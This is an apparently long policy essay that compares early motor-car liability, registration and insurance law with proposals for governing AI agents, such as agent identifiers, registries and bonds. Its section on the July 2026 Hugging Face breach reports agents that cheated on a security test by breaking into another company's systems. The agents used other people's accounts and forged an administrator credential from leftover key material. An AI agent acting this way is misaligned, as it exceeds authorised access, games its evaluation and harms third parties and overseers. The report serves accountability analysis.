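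Cases involving borrowed cars were harder, because the careless driver often had no money and the owner had not been there. According to Branch Lewis's mother, a nineteen-year-old named Percy Pybus drove into a group of children skating and playing in an Atlanta street on a September evening in 1905 and killed her son. Pybus had no licence. The car belonged to Martin Amorous, who kept it at a garage, and Amorous's son had let Pybus take it. Mrs. Lewis sued Amorous and the men who ran the garage. Her lawyers argued that the court should treat a car like a ferocious animal, whose owner has special duties to keep it from hurting people.

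The plaintiff lost her case in the Georgia Court of Appeals' *Lewis v. Amorous* (1907). Judge Powell refused to class cars with "bad dogs, vicious bulls, evil-disposed mules, and the like", and wrote that people had to fear "the ferocity of those who drive them" instead. An owner was liable for a driver's conduct only if the driver was his servant or agent and was doing his business, and lending someone a car did not make the borrower an agent. Powell thought that Georgia would do well to pass motor regulations, as many states had, but that the old precedents would govern until it did.

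The reasoning is hard to fault on its own terms, but it left Mrs. Lewis able to sue only Pybus, who had by then been convicted of involuntary manslaughter and probably had little money to pay her.

Judges elsewhere got around this without giving up the rules of agency. Under the *family-purpose doctrine*, someone who kept a car for his family's use was liable when a relative drove it carelessly, because courts treated the family's pleasure as the owner's business. In *Boes v. Howell* (1918), the Supreme Court of New Mexico upheld a judgment against a father who had let his two sons use the car for their own enjoyment. *The Dangerous Instrumentality Doctrine* (1952), a note in the Florida Law Review, explains that such courts claimed to apply agency law differently without changing it, since otherwise the victim would have to sue a penniless driver whose parent owned the car. The doctrine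 rested on a fiction, because a son driving for fun is not working for his father, but it let victims collect damages.

Florida's judges, unlike Georgia's, treated the car as a dangerous instrument, and according to the same note they were the only ones to do so. In *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), a cashier who drove his employer's car every day hit a motorcyclist while running an errand unrelated to the company's business. Under Georgia's rule the company would have owed nothing, but the Supreme Court of Florida upheld a $7,500 judgment against it by three votes to two. The majority held that a car was almost harmless in a garage but as dangerous as a locomotive on the road, so an owner who entrusted it to someone must answer for that person's negligence. They quoted a Kentucky court that thought cars worse than trains, since people can keep off railway tracks but a car can turn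 anywhere. This rule was still milder than the German keeper's liability, because the victim had to prove that the driver had been careless.

The majority and the dissent in Florida both believed they were applying ordinary law. The majority denied that it had legislated and described its rule as an old principle applied to new conditions. Justice Ellis, dissenting, thought there might be good reasons to make owners pay, but that a court should not "outstrip the lawmaking body". Even if the common law adapts, judges may disagree about what adapting it means, and a widow in Atlanta and one in Pensacola may get different answers for decades.

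The Florida majority also exposed a flaw in a textbook by Xenophon Huddy. In the first edition, Huddy argued that cars were not dangerous because they caused only five of the 3,482 deaths that Chicago's coroners recorded in 1905. He dropped the figure from later editions but kept the conclusion. In 1919, cars killed 420 people in Cook County, which includes Chicago. The National Safety Council believed that deaths were rising almost exactly in line with the number of cars, which would mean that each car was about as dangerous as before. A judge who looked at the five deaths in 1905 had good reason to see no need for a special rule.

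### When makers became answerable

Donald MacPherson was driving his Buick at eight miles per hour when the wooden spokes of one wheel crumbled and he was thrown out. Another company had made the wheel, but Buick could have found the defect by a reasonable inspection and had not made one. MacPherson had bought the car from a dealer, and under the *privity rule* a careless manufacturer generally owed damages only to its direct buyers. New York courts made an exception for things that put human life in imminent danger, and the leading case concerned a jar of poison with a harmless-looking label.

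Benjamin Cardozo, writing for the majority in the New York Court of Appeals' *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), extended the rule on poison to cars by drawing on cases about a painter's scaffold and a large coffee urn. Courts had already held the makers of both liable to people who had no contract with them. Neither product was meant to injure anyone, but each was sure to if it was badly made. Cardozo concluded that a manufacturer must take care if its product will probably endanger life when carelessly made and it knows that people other than the buyer will use the product without testing it again. A car with three seats, designed to go fifty miles per hour, plainly met both conditions. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer, but the dealer was about the only person certain not to ride in the car. Cardozo held that the duty came from the law and did not depend on a contract.

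*MacPherson v. Buick* (1916) is the best example for this view. Without new legislation, one court extended a rule about poison to cars. The decision also protected users of other products, which a 1905 statute about cars probably would not have done. *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026) quotes a standard textbook on American accident law that credits the decision with largely abolishing the privity rule in negligence cases.

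The timing gives this view less support. Americans had been buying cars for about twenty years when Cardozo decided MacPherson v. Buick, and the decision bound only New York. A federal court had recently reached the opposite result in a case about a Cadillac. Chief Judge Bartlett dissented, noting that the wheel company had sold Buick eighty thousand wheels without a known failure of this kind. Cardozo also left open whether the maker of a part could be liable to the person it injured. That question will matter for AI, since a company that licenses a model to hundreds of businesses is like the wheel company in some ways and like Buick in others.

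### Price, convenience and taste

Pearl thinks lawyers give law too much credit for the car's replacement of the horse. Horses needed rest between loads, fell ill and ate whether or not they worked, and in 1913 Munsey's Magazine called the horse "too costly to buy and too costly to keep". Cars were faster, could run all day and were so fashionable that people took out second mortgages to get one. By 1925 the industry had built its twenty-five millionth car, and most sales replaced an older one. As far as Pearl can find, no American jurisdiction banned horses outright from public roads in the early decades of the century, and the bans on horse-drawn carriages that some cities passed later met little resistance. Law served as a "clean-up crew" for the stragglers. Law didn't stop the car either, since almost nowhere except Mount Desert Island in Maine and Nantucket banned it.

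This is a persuasive explanation of why people bought cars, but it explains much less of what happened to everyone else. Buyers weighed a car's price, its speed and what the neighbours would think. As Shavell's argument implies, a market leaves out the danger to pedestrians until some rule makes buyers or sellers pay for it.

Pearl herself gives the example that is hardest to square with this view. Early in the twentieth century, Chicago left its elevated trains and streetcars largely to the companies that ran them, in the belief that transit should be kept out of politics. The cars were so crowded that passengers clung to the steps, and some were knocked off or crushed. Streetcars killed 21 people between 5 March and 25 April 1906, and the year's total had reached 132 by the end of November. The aldermen acted only after a girl fell to her death from a packed platform and the newspapers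 took up the story. Many of the dead were paying customers who had no better way to get to work, so their displeasure put little pressure on the companies.

Ordinary law can also adapt to the disadvantage of a space's older users, because the common law does not guarantee their place in it. Before 1890, Pearl reports, a pile of manure was a legal nuisance only if people could see or smell it. Once scientists showed that flies bred there and carried disease, stables that had been a normal part of city life became a public danger, and litigation over their noise and smell increased. If driverless cars prove much safer, she expects a similar change, in which a court might one day find it negligent to let a person drive. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that insists on having people do what an agent does more reliably.

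### Why early cases mislead

Kyle Graham's survey of how American accident law adapted to cars, aircraft, radio, television and Tasers is the most useful test of this view, because he examines the process the view relies on. He finds five recurring problems.

1. The first cases may be untypical of later ones, and yet the rules they produce can last.
2. Judges draw analogies from what a new thing looks like, and these wear badly.
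3. It is hard to separate a new machine's unreasonable risks from the benefits people expect of it.
4. Early users who are hurt have trouble identifying a claim and winning it.
5. Lawyers unsure of winning may not sue at all, so courts can go for years with few cases.

Suits about frightened horses taught judges very little about streets where cars had replaced horses. Courts also kept applying rules about borrowed cars that were made when few people owned one. The Georgia Court of Appeals (1911), for example, followed *Lewis v. Amorous* in a case where an employee had taken his employer's car to dinner against instructions. The accident predated the state's motor act of 1910, and the judges did not consider whether the act had changed the law.

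Powell and the Florida majority show the difference between bad and good analogies. Powell asked whether a car was like a fierce animal, pictured one standing in a garage, and answered no. The Florida judges compared what a moving car does with what a locomotive does. Their comparison aged better because it rested on weight and speed rather than appearance. Lawyers now have the same trouble choosing an analogy for driverless cars. *Putting the Reins on Autonomous Vehicle Liability* considers elevators, autopilots and human beings before arguing for horses, which, like driverless cars, perceive their surroundings. For AI agents, the word "agent" may itself be a risky analogy, because it suggests an employee with wages and a reputation to lose.

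Early users fared badly because nobody yet knew what made a car sound. *Scientific American* remarked in 1900 that many accidents had happened because tyres came off the wheels that steered the car. When something went wrong, it was often impossible to tell whether the car or the driver was at fault, and people tended to blame the driver, above all for speeding. That helps explain why *MacPherson v. Buick*, which held a manufacturer liable for a defective wheel, was not decided until 1916. People whose AI agents go wrong today are likely to be blamed for writing poor instructions.

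The shortage of cases is the most damaging of the five, since judges cannot learn from suits that nobody brings. A lack of lawsuits is also poor evidence that nobody is being hurt. A defender of the view can answer that legislators know just as little in the early years and are slower to correct their mistakes, and Georgia's limit of six miles per hour on curves supports this. But legislators can at least hold hearings and order statistics, whereas a judge has to wait for someone to sue.

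### Agency law and software design

*Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025), by a law professor and a computer scientist, is the most developed version of this view for AI. It responds to scholars who want regulation before agents cause havoc, and it starts from *agency law*, the rules about people who act on behalf of others. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to get an urgent document to a city 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a courier that charges $150, though another would have charged $75. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because authority covers what an agent reasonably believes the principal (the person the agent acts for) wants, not only what the principal spelled out. If so, the manager must reimburse the assistant.

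Agency law also protects the outsider who deals with the agent. If the assistant buys goods without revealing that he is acting for someone else, the seller can hold him personally to the contract, so he has a reason to disclose it. None of these incentives work on software, because a program cannot be fined or jailed. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) makes this point and proposes that developers build loyalty and disclosure into *value alignment*, the training meant to keep a model's behaviour in line with human values. Desai and Riedl use agency law by analogy, as a list of harms to prevent, and leave much of the prevention to engineers.

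This view relies mainly on the *application programming interface* (API), a fixed set of requests that one program may make of another. A shop's interface might let an agent look up a price and place an order, but reject everything else. A human assistant can exceed his authority and face the consequences later, but an agent confined to the interface can make only the requests it allows. Systems of this kind already support more than a trillion dollars of online retail in the United States, with established ways to verify payments and undo mistakes. On this view, fears of agents ordering a thousand pizzas overlook these safeguards.

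Markets do seem to work well where the principal bears the loss from an agent's mistake, because the principal then has reason to care without a statute. Desai and Riedl mention a founder whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices. He honoured the quotes and kept testing the software to prevent more errors. When Anthropic let its model Claude run a small shop in its office, the model sold goods at a loss and stocked up on tungsten cubes.

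The case that law and markets will adapt is weaker for outsiders. An interface restrains only the agents that use it, and an agent can bypass it by using an ordinary browser to visit pages made for people. Farrar (2026) reports in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so to cheat on a security test. No interface had offered them that option. Better training might have stopped them, but loyalty alone would not have, because a loyal agent may serve its principal at a stranger's expense. Desai and Riedl recognise that computer science has neglected third parties. Disclosure would help a seller who needs to know whom he is dealing with, but it does little for someone who never chose to deal with the agent, just as pedestrians in 1905 had not chosen to deal with cars.

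### The cost of waiting

Other writers point to the harm that delay causes. In R Street's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer recall that Congress took up two bills in 2017 to set up a federal framework for driverless cars, and that both failed. More than 278,000 people died on American roads from 2018 to 2024. Frazier and Thierer concede that the bills would not have prevented every death, but call the loss an "invisible graveyard". They see the same mistake coming in the more than 1,500 AI proposals pending across the country.

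Ordinary law has a real gap, because courts hear from people whom a machine has injured and never from people whom it would have saved. But the figure of 278,000 is of little use without an estimate of how many driverless cars companies would have put on the road, and how soon, if the bills had passed. In 2018, immature technology probably held the cars back at least as much as state law did.

They also want Congress to stop states from regulating the development of AI models and to set one national policy. That would be an early special rule too, like the federal licensing law that car makers wanted in 1907. Someone who trusts judges and markets to evolve ought to be nearly as wary of one premature federal statute as of fifty state ones.

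### Courts and legislatures in late 2026

Judges have ruled mostly on what AI systems told people, and seldom on what agents did. The best-known case began in 2022, when Air Canada's chatbot promised a passenger a discount that the airline then refused to give. The company argued before a civil tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in 2024 and, without needing an AI statute, held the airline as responsible for its chatbot as for the rest of its website. Schneier would generalise the result, so that firms must stand by what their software does just as they must stand by what their human writers and negotiators do.

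The German ruling on Google's search summaries follows the same logic. Schneier explains that a telephone company is not liable for what callers say, while a newspaper is liable for what it prints. Since 1996 American law has shielded internet companies from liability for other people's words on their services, but it is hard to present a summary rewritten by an AI system as someone else's words. In Canada the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender. Schneier estimates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries every second, but he applies a 10% error rate to all Google searches, and not every search produces a summary. He also includes the condition "if the German ruling holds".

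All of these disputes are about false statements, which courts have handled for centuries. If Kyle Graham is right, they may fade as the early lawsuits over horses frightened by cars did. An agent that deletes a stranger's files or breaks into a server raises Barrow's question of whether an owner is liable for an errand he never ordered. Under traditional agency rules, a company could plead that its agent had acted on its own, much as Southern Cotton Oil did.

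California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The law changes little else. Plaintiffs must still prove their case, usually including carelessness, and defendants may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that the plaintiff was partly to blame. For people who favour ordinary law, this is close to ideal legislation because it removes one bad argument and leaves the rest to the courts.

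The European Union has gone further by extending an existing rule. Since 1985 its law has made producers strictly liable for injuries from defective products. A revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It also addresses the difficulty of proof that defeated many early motorists. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court may presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. A developer can also be liable for a defect that arises after release, such as one caused by an update it controls. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but abandoned it in 2025.

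The directive protects individuals who suffer injury, damage to private property or loss of personal data, so a business cannot claim under it when someone else's agent damages its servers. It also excludes purely financial loss, so a man whose agent spends his savings on the wrong flights cannot claim either. Both have to rely on contract or negligence.

Ordinary law has more trouble when there is nobody to sue. Farrar describes a framework by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard, who sort AI systems the way medieval English law sorted dogs and wild animals. The framework revives the comparison that Judge Powell dismissed with ridicule, but on better grounds, because it classifies a system by how dangerous it is and whether anyone can be held to account for it. It treats a city's advice chatbot as a Pomeranian. New York's embarrassed the city by telling business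 owners that they could serve cheese a rat had nibbled, but the city could be held to account. An emergency-room triage system is a pit bull, which needs closer regulation but still has an owner. Freely copied models are foxes, and dangerous agents that no identifiable person controls are wolves. Weinstock and his colleagues doubt that existing law could hold anyone responsible for the wolves. The Florida judges of 1920 did not have this difficulty, partly because a statute had already made car owners register and display number plates.

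## The view that machines should be registered, licensed and insured

Mrs. Lewis knew that Percy Pybus had killed her son, but he probably could not have paid her damages. If he had driven off unrecognised, she would not even have known his name. People who hold the third view want legislators to deal with these problems before writing detailed rules of conduct. A speed limit has little effect if the police cannot identify the driver, and damages are worth nothing if the driver cannot pay them.

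The best argument for this order is that legislators need less foresight to set up institutions than to write good conduct rules, which require them to know what good conduct is. In a machine's early years they usually don't. Britain set a speed limit of twenty miles per hour in 1903, abolished it for private cars in 1930, and imposed a limit of thirty in built-up areas in 1935. The number plates introduced with the 1903 limit outlasted these changes. Plates are equally useful under negligence and strict liability, so legislators can require them before choosing between the two. Registers and insurance claims also provide facts about who crashes and how, including in accidents that never reach a court. This partly answers Kyle Graham's point that judges cannot learn from suits that nobody brings.

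### The driver nobody could find

New York made car owners register with the state in 1901 and put their initials on the back of the car in letters at least three inches high. Two owners could have the same initials, and the state soon changed to numbers. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903 gave each car a unique mark, which local councils recorded against the owner's name. After an accident the driver had to stop and, if asked, give his name and address, the owner's name and address, and the car's number.

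A number plate leads only to the car's keeper. *Formalising Surveillance and Identity* (2014) explains that a British car has exactly one registered keeper but many people may be insured to drive it, so the driver on a given day may have only a loose connection to the keeper. The 1903 Act dealt with this by requiring the owner to give any information he had that might identify the driver. The plate therefore worked together with duties to answer questions.

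State borders also caused problems. Congress did not pass the national registration law that car makers wanted in 1907, and a person injured by a visiting motorist might have had to sue him in his home state. Massachusetts addressed this by treating visiting motorists as having appointed a state official to receive lawsuits for them, and the US Supreme Court upheld the rule in 1927. An AI agent's principal is even more likely than a motorist to be in another jurisdiction, so a similar rule for agents could matter as much as the identifier.

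### The driver who should not have been driving

The Act of 1903 also required drivers to have a licence, which cost five shillings a year and involved no test. Parliament did not make tests compulsory for new drivers until 1935. Missouri began licensing drivers in 1903 but did not test them until 1952.

For more than thirty years, Britain licensed drivers without testing them. These licences were still useful because magistrates could record a conviction on a licence or suspend it, so a dangerous driver could lose his right to drive even though nobody had yet agreed on what a competent driver should be able to do. A test would have required that agreement, as well as examiners. But untested licences did nothing to stop a bad driver before his first conviction, by which time he might already have hurt someone.

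### The driver who could not pay

Connecticut passed the first American *financial-responsibility law* in 1925. It required a motorist who had caused a serious accident to prove that he could pay for any future one. The law cost little to run and left careful drivers alone, but it did not ensure that the victim of a motorist's first accident would be compensated.

From 1 January 1927, owners in Massachusetts could not register a car without insurance or a bond that would pay at least $5,000 for injury to one person. The state already registered cars, so it could enforce the rule by refusing a number plate. Insurers disliked the law, partly because it pressed them to cover drivers they would rather have turned down. No other state followed for almost thirty years. Britain made insurance against injury to other people compulsory in its Road Traffic Act of 1930.

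Even then, some victims had nobody to claim from, because the driver had disappeared or was driving illegally without insurance. In 1946 British motor insurers set up the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which they all fund, to compensate people injured by uninsured drivers. It later compensated victims of untraced drivers too.

Insurance guarantees payment, but it makes drivers careful only if insurers can tell who is careful. In the earlier example, a driver had too little money to pay for an accident costing 100, and care cost him 2 and cut the risk from 10% to 5%. Suppose he must now buy full cover, and the insurer charges what it expects to pay out. If it can observe how he drives, it charges him 10 for careless driving and 5 for careful driving. Care then saves him 5 and costs him 2, so he drives carefully. If the insurer can't tell the difference, he pays the same premium either way, and he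 has less reason to be careful than he had without insurance. Some economists have found signs of this effect in accident figures. Insurers try to limit it by raising premiums after a claim and by making drivers pay the first part of any loss.

The *Columbia plan* of 1932 went further than compulsory insurance. A committee of lawyers and social scientists at Columbia University studied thousands of accidents and found that victims usually received something if the driver was insured and usually nothing if he was not. People with minor injuries often got more than they had lost, because insurers paid to get rid of small claims, while people with grave injuries got far too little. The committee proposed that every car owner carry insurance that paid victims without proof of fault, on a fixed scale similar to workers' compensation. In return, victims would lose the right to sue for larger sums,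 including damages for pain.

No American state adopted the plan at the time. The Canadian province of Saskatchewan passed a similar law in 1946, and Massachusetts adopted a limited form of *no-fault insurance* in 1970. Opponents mainly argued that a careful driver's premium would help pay for careless people's injuries. Supporters thought this was fair in return for prompt payment, because it was hard to reconstruct a collision months later from the memories of frightened witnesses.

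| Problem | Answer for cars | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can trace the driver | Number plates and a register | An identifier that a registry links to the agent's principal |
| The driver is unfit | Licences that a court can suspend, and much later tests | Credentials that an issuer can revoke, and certificates of testing |
| The driver cannot pay | Financial-responsibility laws, then compulsory insurance | Bonds and liability insurance |
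| The victim cannot prove fault | The Columbia plan | Fixed payments without proof of fault |

### A number plate for software

An *agent identifier* is a credential that lets people trace an agent's actions to a responsible person or organisation. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already suggested that unique identifiers could link an action to the agent's user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that each identifier refer to an *instance*, roughly one user's continuous session with an AI system. A label for the whole system would be too coarse, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently if one user gives harmful instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. The identifier would come with information such as a description of the system, a record of past incidents and links to any instances that created this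 one or were created by it.

The later paper *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separates three functions that a number plate and its paperwork combine. *Identity binding* checks who a person or company is and links that identity to an agent, as a registry links a car to its keeper. *Certification* provides assurance about the agent, such as which tools it can use or how often a person reviews its work. An *agent ID* holds both the identity link and the certifications.

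Hadfield and colleagues describe a single design, developed at a workshop in August 2026, that combines these ideas. Suppose a builder wants an agent to buy his timber.

1. The builder registers the agent with a registry that a third party runs, and the registry records him as its principal.
2. The registry issues a *pairwise pseudonymous identifier*. It is pseudonymous because it does not contain the builder's name. In identity systems, pairwise means that each business sees a different identifier, so the timber merchant and a paint shop cannot match their records to follow him around.
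3. The registry also holds an *agent profile*, which lists the AI model and other components, the builder's identity, and what he has authorised the agent to do. It might also state the agent's purpose.
4. The merchant decides how much to check. For a few planks he may check nothing, or only that the identifier is genuine. For an order worth thousands he may ask the registry whether the agent has authority to spend that much.
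5. If the agent causes harm, legal process can make the registry, or a neutral body that holds the sensitive records, disclose who the principal is.

The last step copies the most useful feature of the number plate. In 1904 anybody could read the plate on a car, but they had to ask the council for the owner's name.

The two sets of proposals differ over how much a stranger should see. Chan and his co-authors mainly wanted to give the other party enough information, including an agent's past incidents, to decide whether to deal with it. The workshop's participants would hide most of this information until somebody needs it. That protects the builder better but gives the merchant less warning, which is probably right for buying planks but wrong for a bank transfer. The workshop's design allows either level of disclosure.

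The workshop's design is voluntary, and Hadfield and colleagues say it needs no new legislation or government body. The analogy with cars is weakest here, because a policeman could see that a car had no plate, and the missing plate was an offence in itself. If an agent uses an ordinary browser, a website's owner cannot tell that it has no identifier, so honest operators will register and the other operators' agents will pass as human.

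*How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes a legal requirement that agents taking economically significant actions present credentials and that businesses check them, much as banks check their customers. A business that failed to check might share liability for any resulting harm. Each agent would be registered to an *A-corp*, a company that people own and agents operate. The credential would usually identify the company but not the human principal, whose name would be available to investigators. People acting for themselves would not have to show anything. This exemption may be hard to maintain, because a business that must refuse unregistered agents will want some way to tell that its other visitors are people.

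### Signatures, payments and registers in use

Parts of this system already exist. In 2025 Cloudflare and other companies began using a method called Web Bot Auth, in which an operator holds a secret key and publishes a matching public one on its own website. The agent signs each request with the secret key, and the receiving site checks the signature against the public one. The signature soon expires, so a thief who copies it gains little. This is more reliable than having a bot state its name, which any other bot can copy. But the method identifies the company that runs the agent and not the customer who sent it.

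Payment systems need more information, because a shop wants proof that the customer agreed. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a customer who is present signs the exact contents and price of the basket. A customer who wants the agent to buy something later signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. In October 2025, Visa announced a protocol that uses signatures to let shops distinguish approved shopping agents from other bots.

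Several bodies hope to run the registers. McConvey (2026) reports in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* that the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, which oversees a worldwide system of codes for companies, has proposed a verifiable code that would establish who sent an agent, what it may do and for how long. Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* describes a draft specification that ties an agent to a web domain and a public log. This is easy to automate, but control of a web address does not by itself identify a person whom a victim can sue. Vint Cerf, one of the designers of the internet, joined another identity project in July 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Vint Cerf wants to give AI agents an identity*. Motor registers were also fragmented at first, but each car belonged to a known place.

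Estonia's prime minister announced in June 2026 that AI agents would get official ID numbers. Stan (2026), in *Estonia to give AI agents their own ID numbers*, explains that people could then let a bot act for them without giving it their whole digital identity. According to Ilves (2026), in *Built for Delegation*, the plan extends Estonia's existing system for delegating authority to agents that act on behalf of users. It does not make the agents legal persons, although some newspapers took it to mean legal rights for software. Most governments have less to build on. Doug Cossa, an American intelligence official, said in August that the US government had no unified way to establish an agent's identity across its agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

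*What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) points out that knowing who sent an agent does not settle whether it may do what it is trying to do. A site may need only proof that somebody authorised the agent to spend a hundred pounds, without needing to know who. Motor traffic used a plate to identify the car and a separate licence to show that the driver was allowed to drive. It would be a mistake to expect one agent identifier to do both jobs.

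### The Hugging Face breach as a test of tracing

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that intruders had entered part of its systems. Its own AI tools had reconstructed the attack in detail from more than 17,000 recorded events and shown that an autonomous agent system had carried it out. But Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was behind the agents, or whether it was a commercial service or one that anybody could download. The company was in a similar position to a road accident victim who could describe how the car had moved but had not seen its number plate.

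Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. It had reduced their safeguards for the security test on which they were trying to cheat. OpenAI's security staff had noticed unusual activity on their own side, but the company reportedly took about a week to realise that its agent was responsible (Stimson, 2026, *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week*). *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that a monitoring tool had alerted the company on 27 June to agents moving through its network, and that staff decided the test could continue.

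So investigators did trace the agents, as Hadfield and colleagues say, but the decisive evidence came from the company responsible, which had kept records and came forward. Ordinary accountability could then begin, and by late August the attorney general of Alabama had subpoenaed OpenAI. A criminal running a downloaded model on rented computers would have kept fewer records and would not have come forward.

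An agent identifier probably would not have helped. The agents had no permission to be on the internet, so they would not have presented one. They also used other people's accounts on four services, and tracing those accounts would have led to innocent users, as the plate on a stolen car leads to its owner. Sabin adds that another OpenAI model found signing-key material left over from earlier agent activity and used it to create a new administrator credential. An agent that can reach the key that signs its identifier can also create new identifiers.

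The breach better supports the duties that went with the number plate. A driver in 1904 had to stop and give his name, and the owner had to help the police identify him. A law for agents could similarly require operators to keep records of what their agents do outside the company, search those records when a victim reports an attack, and admit promptly to any attack their agents made. Such a law would not catch a determined criminal, but the 1903 Act did not catch every hit-and-run driver either.

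### Who will insure an agent?

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk, and many would prefer not to cover it under ordinary policies. Late in 2025 the insurers AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked regulators to approve AI exclusions. Berkley's wording was broad enough to exclude claims arising from almost any use of AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm connected with generative AI from a business's general liability cover. A business's existing policy may therefore not cover its AI agents.

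Other insurers sell cover for AI specifically. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers claims against a business when an AI tool performs worse than expected. If a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%, the policy could pay. This helps the buyer, but it is a poor fit for an agent that works as well as expected and damages a stranger's property. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a standard for agents and an audit against it. That is closer to what the Massachusetts legislature and the later driving examiners did together, and it gives the insurer the information it needs to charge careful operators less.

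Agents ought to be easier to observe than drivers, because a log can record every action an agent takes, whereas an insurer in 1927 never saw how its customers drove. In the worked example, the premium rewards care only when the insurer can observe it.

The bigger difficulty is that many agents can fail at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance a year of a loss of 100, so it expects to pay 10,000 in total. If the losses are independent, as most car crashes are, the total will rarely exceed 12,000, and a premium of 1.2 from each business will nearly always be enough. Now suppose that all the businesses use the same AI model and that the 1% is the chance of a faulty update that hits every one of them. The expected total is still 10,000, but in a year with a faulty update the insurer owes a million and has collected 12,000. Even if the law required this insurance,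 the insurer could not pay all the claims. Legislators could require cover for everyday losses, as Massachusetts did with its $5,000, and leave disasters to the developer or the state.

A bond is an alternative for agents that insurers will not cover. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Kevin Werbach, a legal scholar, for a tiered register modelled on company law. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier, and the wider scheme would combine a bond with limits on liability and a procedure for settling disputes. Insurers and courts could consult the register. The limits on liability need scrutiny, because a small bond in return for broad immunity would leave some victims uncompensated, as penniless drivers did, but with official approval.

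A version of the Columbia plan might suit small losses from agents, for much the same reason that its designers gave. A shop that loses three hundred pounds to an agent's mistake cannot afford an expert to show whether the model, the software or the instructions were at fault. If the agent's operator had to carry insurance that paid such claims on a fixed scale, nobody would need to establish fault. At present the shop's best hope is usually its own insurance, which may also pay without proof of fault, but the shop has to buy that policy itself. Insurers or developers could finance a common fund for harm by unidentified agents, as British insurers did for harm by untraced drivers.

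### Privacy, borrowed plates and copies

An agent's requests can reveal more about its user than ordinary browsing does. Flanagan compares visiting a few airline websites with telling an agent to find a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and allows for a job interview that the user's current employer must not hear about. A lasting identifier could link many such errands to one person. Pairwise identifiers, which differ for each shop, make it harder for shops to link them, but the registry still can. Chan and colleagues (2024) warn that hackers could steal such a database and that governments could force its holder to reveal who uses which agent. They also fear that companies would rank users by the records attached to their agents.

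Number plates give some reason to worry that registering agents would make it easier to track people. In 1904 a constable had to read a plate and write it down, so the register was of little use for tracking. Police cameras now read plates automatically and store the results, which Parliament never considered in 1903. Software can read agent identifiers in bulk from the first day, so the register needs to start with rules on who may look them up and keep them. Not requiring identifiers for low-risk activities would protect privacy more than any promise of confidentiality.

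Forging an agent's ID is easier to prevent than lending one to another agent. Chan and colleagues list three kinds of forgery attack: somebody alters a genuine ID on its way to the recipient, invents an ID and attributes it to a trusted issuer, or attaches another agent's genuine ID to their own agent. Digital signatures can defeat the first two, and a secure link between an ID and the agent's messages can defeat the third. But a registered agent can still buy something and pass it to an unregistered one, much as an adult can buy beer for a teenager. Innocent people are at risk if investigators trust the system too much, so investigators should use an identifier to start an inquiry and never as the only evidence against its holder.

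Certificates can also be worthless. TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often did not check them, and Chan and colleagues cite a study that found the certified sites less trustworthy than the others. Dishonest sites had the most to gain from the badge. The British driving licence, issued without a test, at least did not mislead people, since nobody thought it proved that the holder could drive.

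Identical copies make agents harder to number than cars. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents from the same release have the same digital fingerprint, so it cannot tell them apart. The obvious remedy is to number each running copy. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) would also give every sub-agent its own identifier with a verifiable link to its parent, though a user can evade the link by pasting the contents of one session into another. Exact numbering matters more for finding and switching off a misbehaving copy than for compensation, because a firm that owns a hundred identical vans is liable for all of them, and the same can hold for a principal with a hundred copies of an agent.

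Small developers have the strongest complaint. A large company can build identifiers into its service and spread the cost of audits and insurance over millions of customers. Someone who runs an agent on a home computer might be locked out of websites or have to rent an agent from one of those companies. Chan and colleagues suggest copying Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues websites' security certificates automatically and without charge. They also recommend that, for now, services slow down agents without IDs rather than refuse them. Free registration would remove one barrier, but insurance would still cost money. Massachusetts faced a similar problem in 1927 and let motorists whom insurers turned down appeal to a state board.

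Exempting harmless activity would also reduce the burden. Hadfield and colleagues note that people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash, and they would require more of an agent that rents AI chips or orders biological materials than of one that makes ordinary purchases. Similarly, British law required plates and insurance of motorists but never of cyclists. This line is harder to draw for software, because a home-made agent that only reads public pages can later be given a payment card. A registry could require registration when the agent gets the card.

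## The view that people and places should adapt to the machines

Registers and insurance change what a motorist owes other people, but they don't change the street. Motordom wanted the street to change, because nobody could drive fast among children and pushcarts. People who take the fourth view of AI agents reason similarly. They think agents are useful and will stay, and that websites and office procedures designed without them in mind should change.

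### Motordom's case

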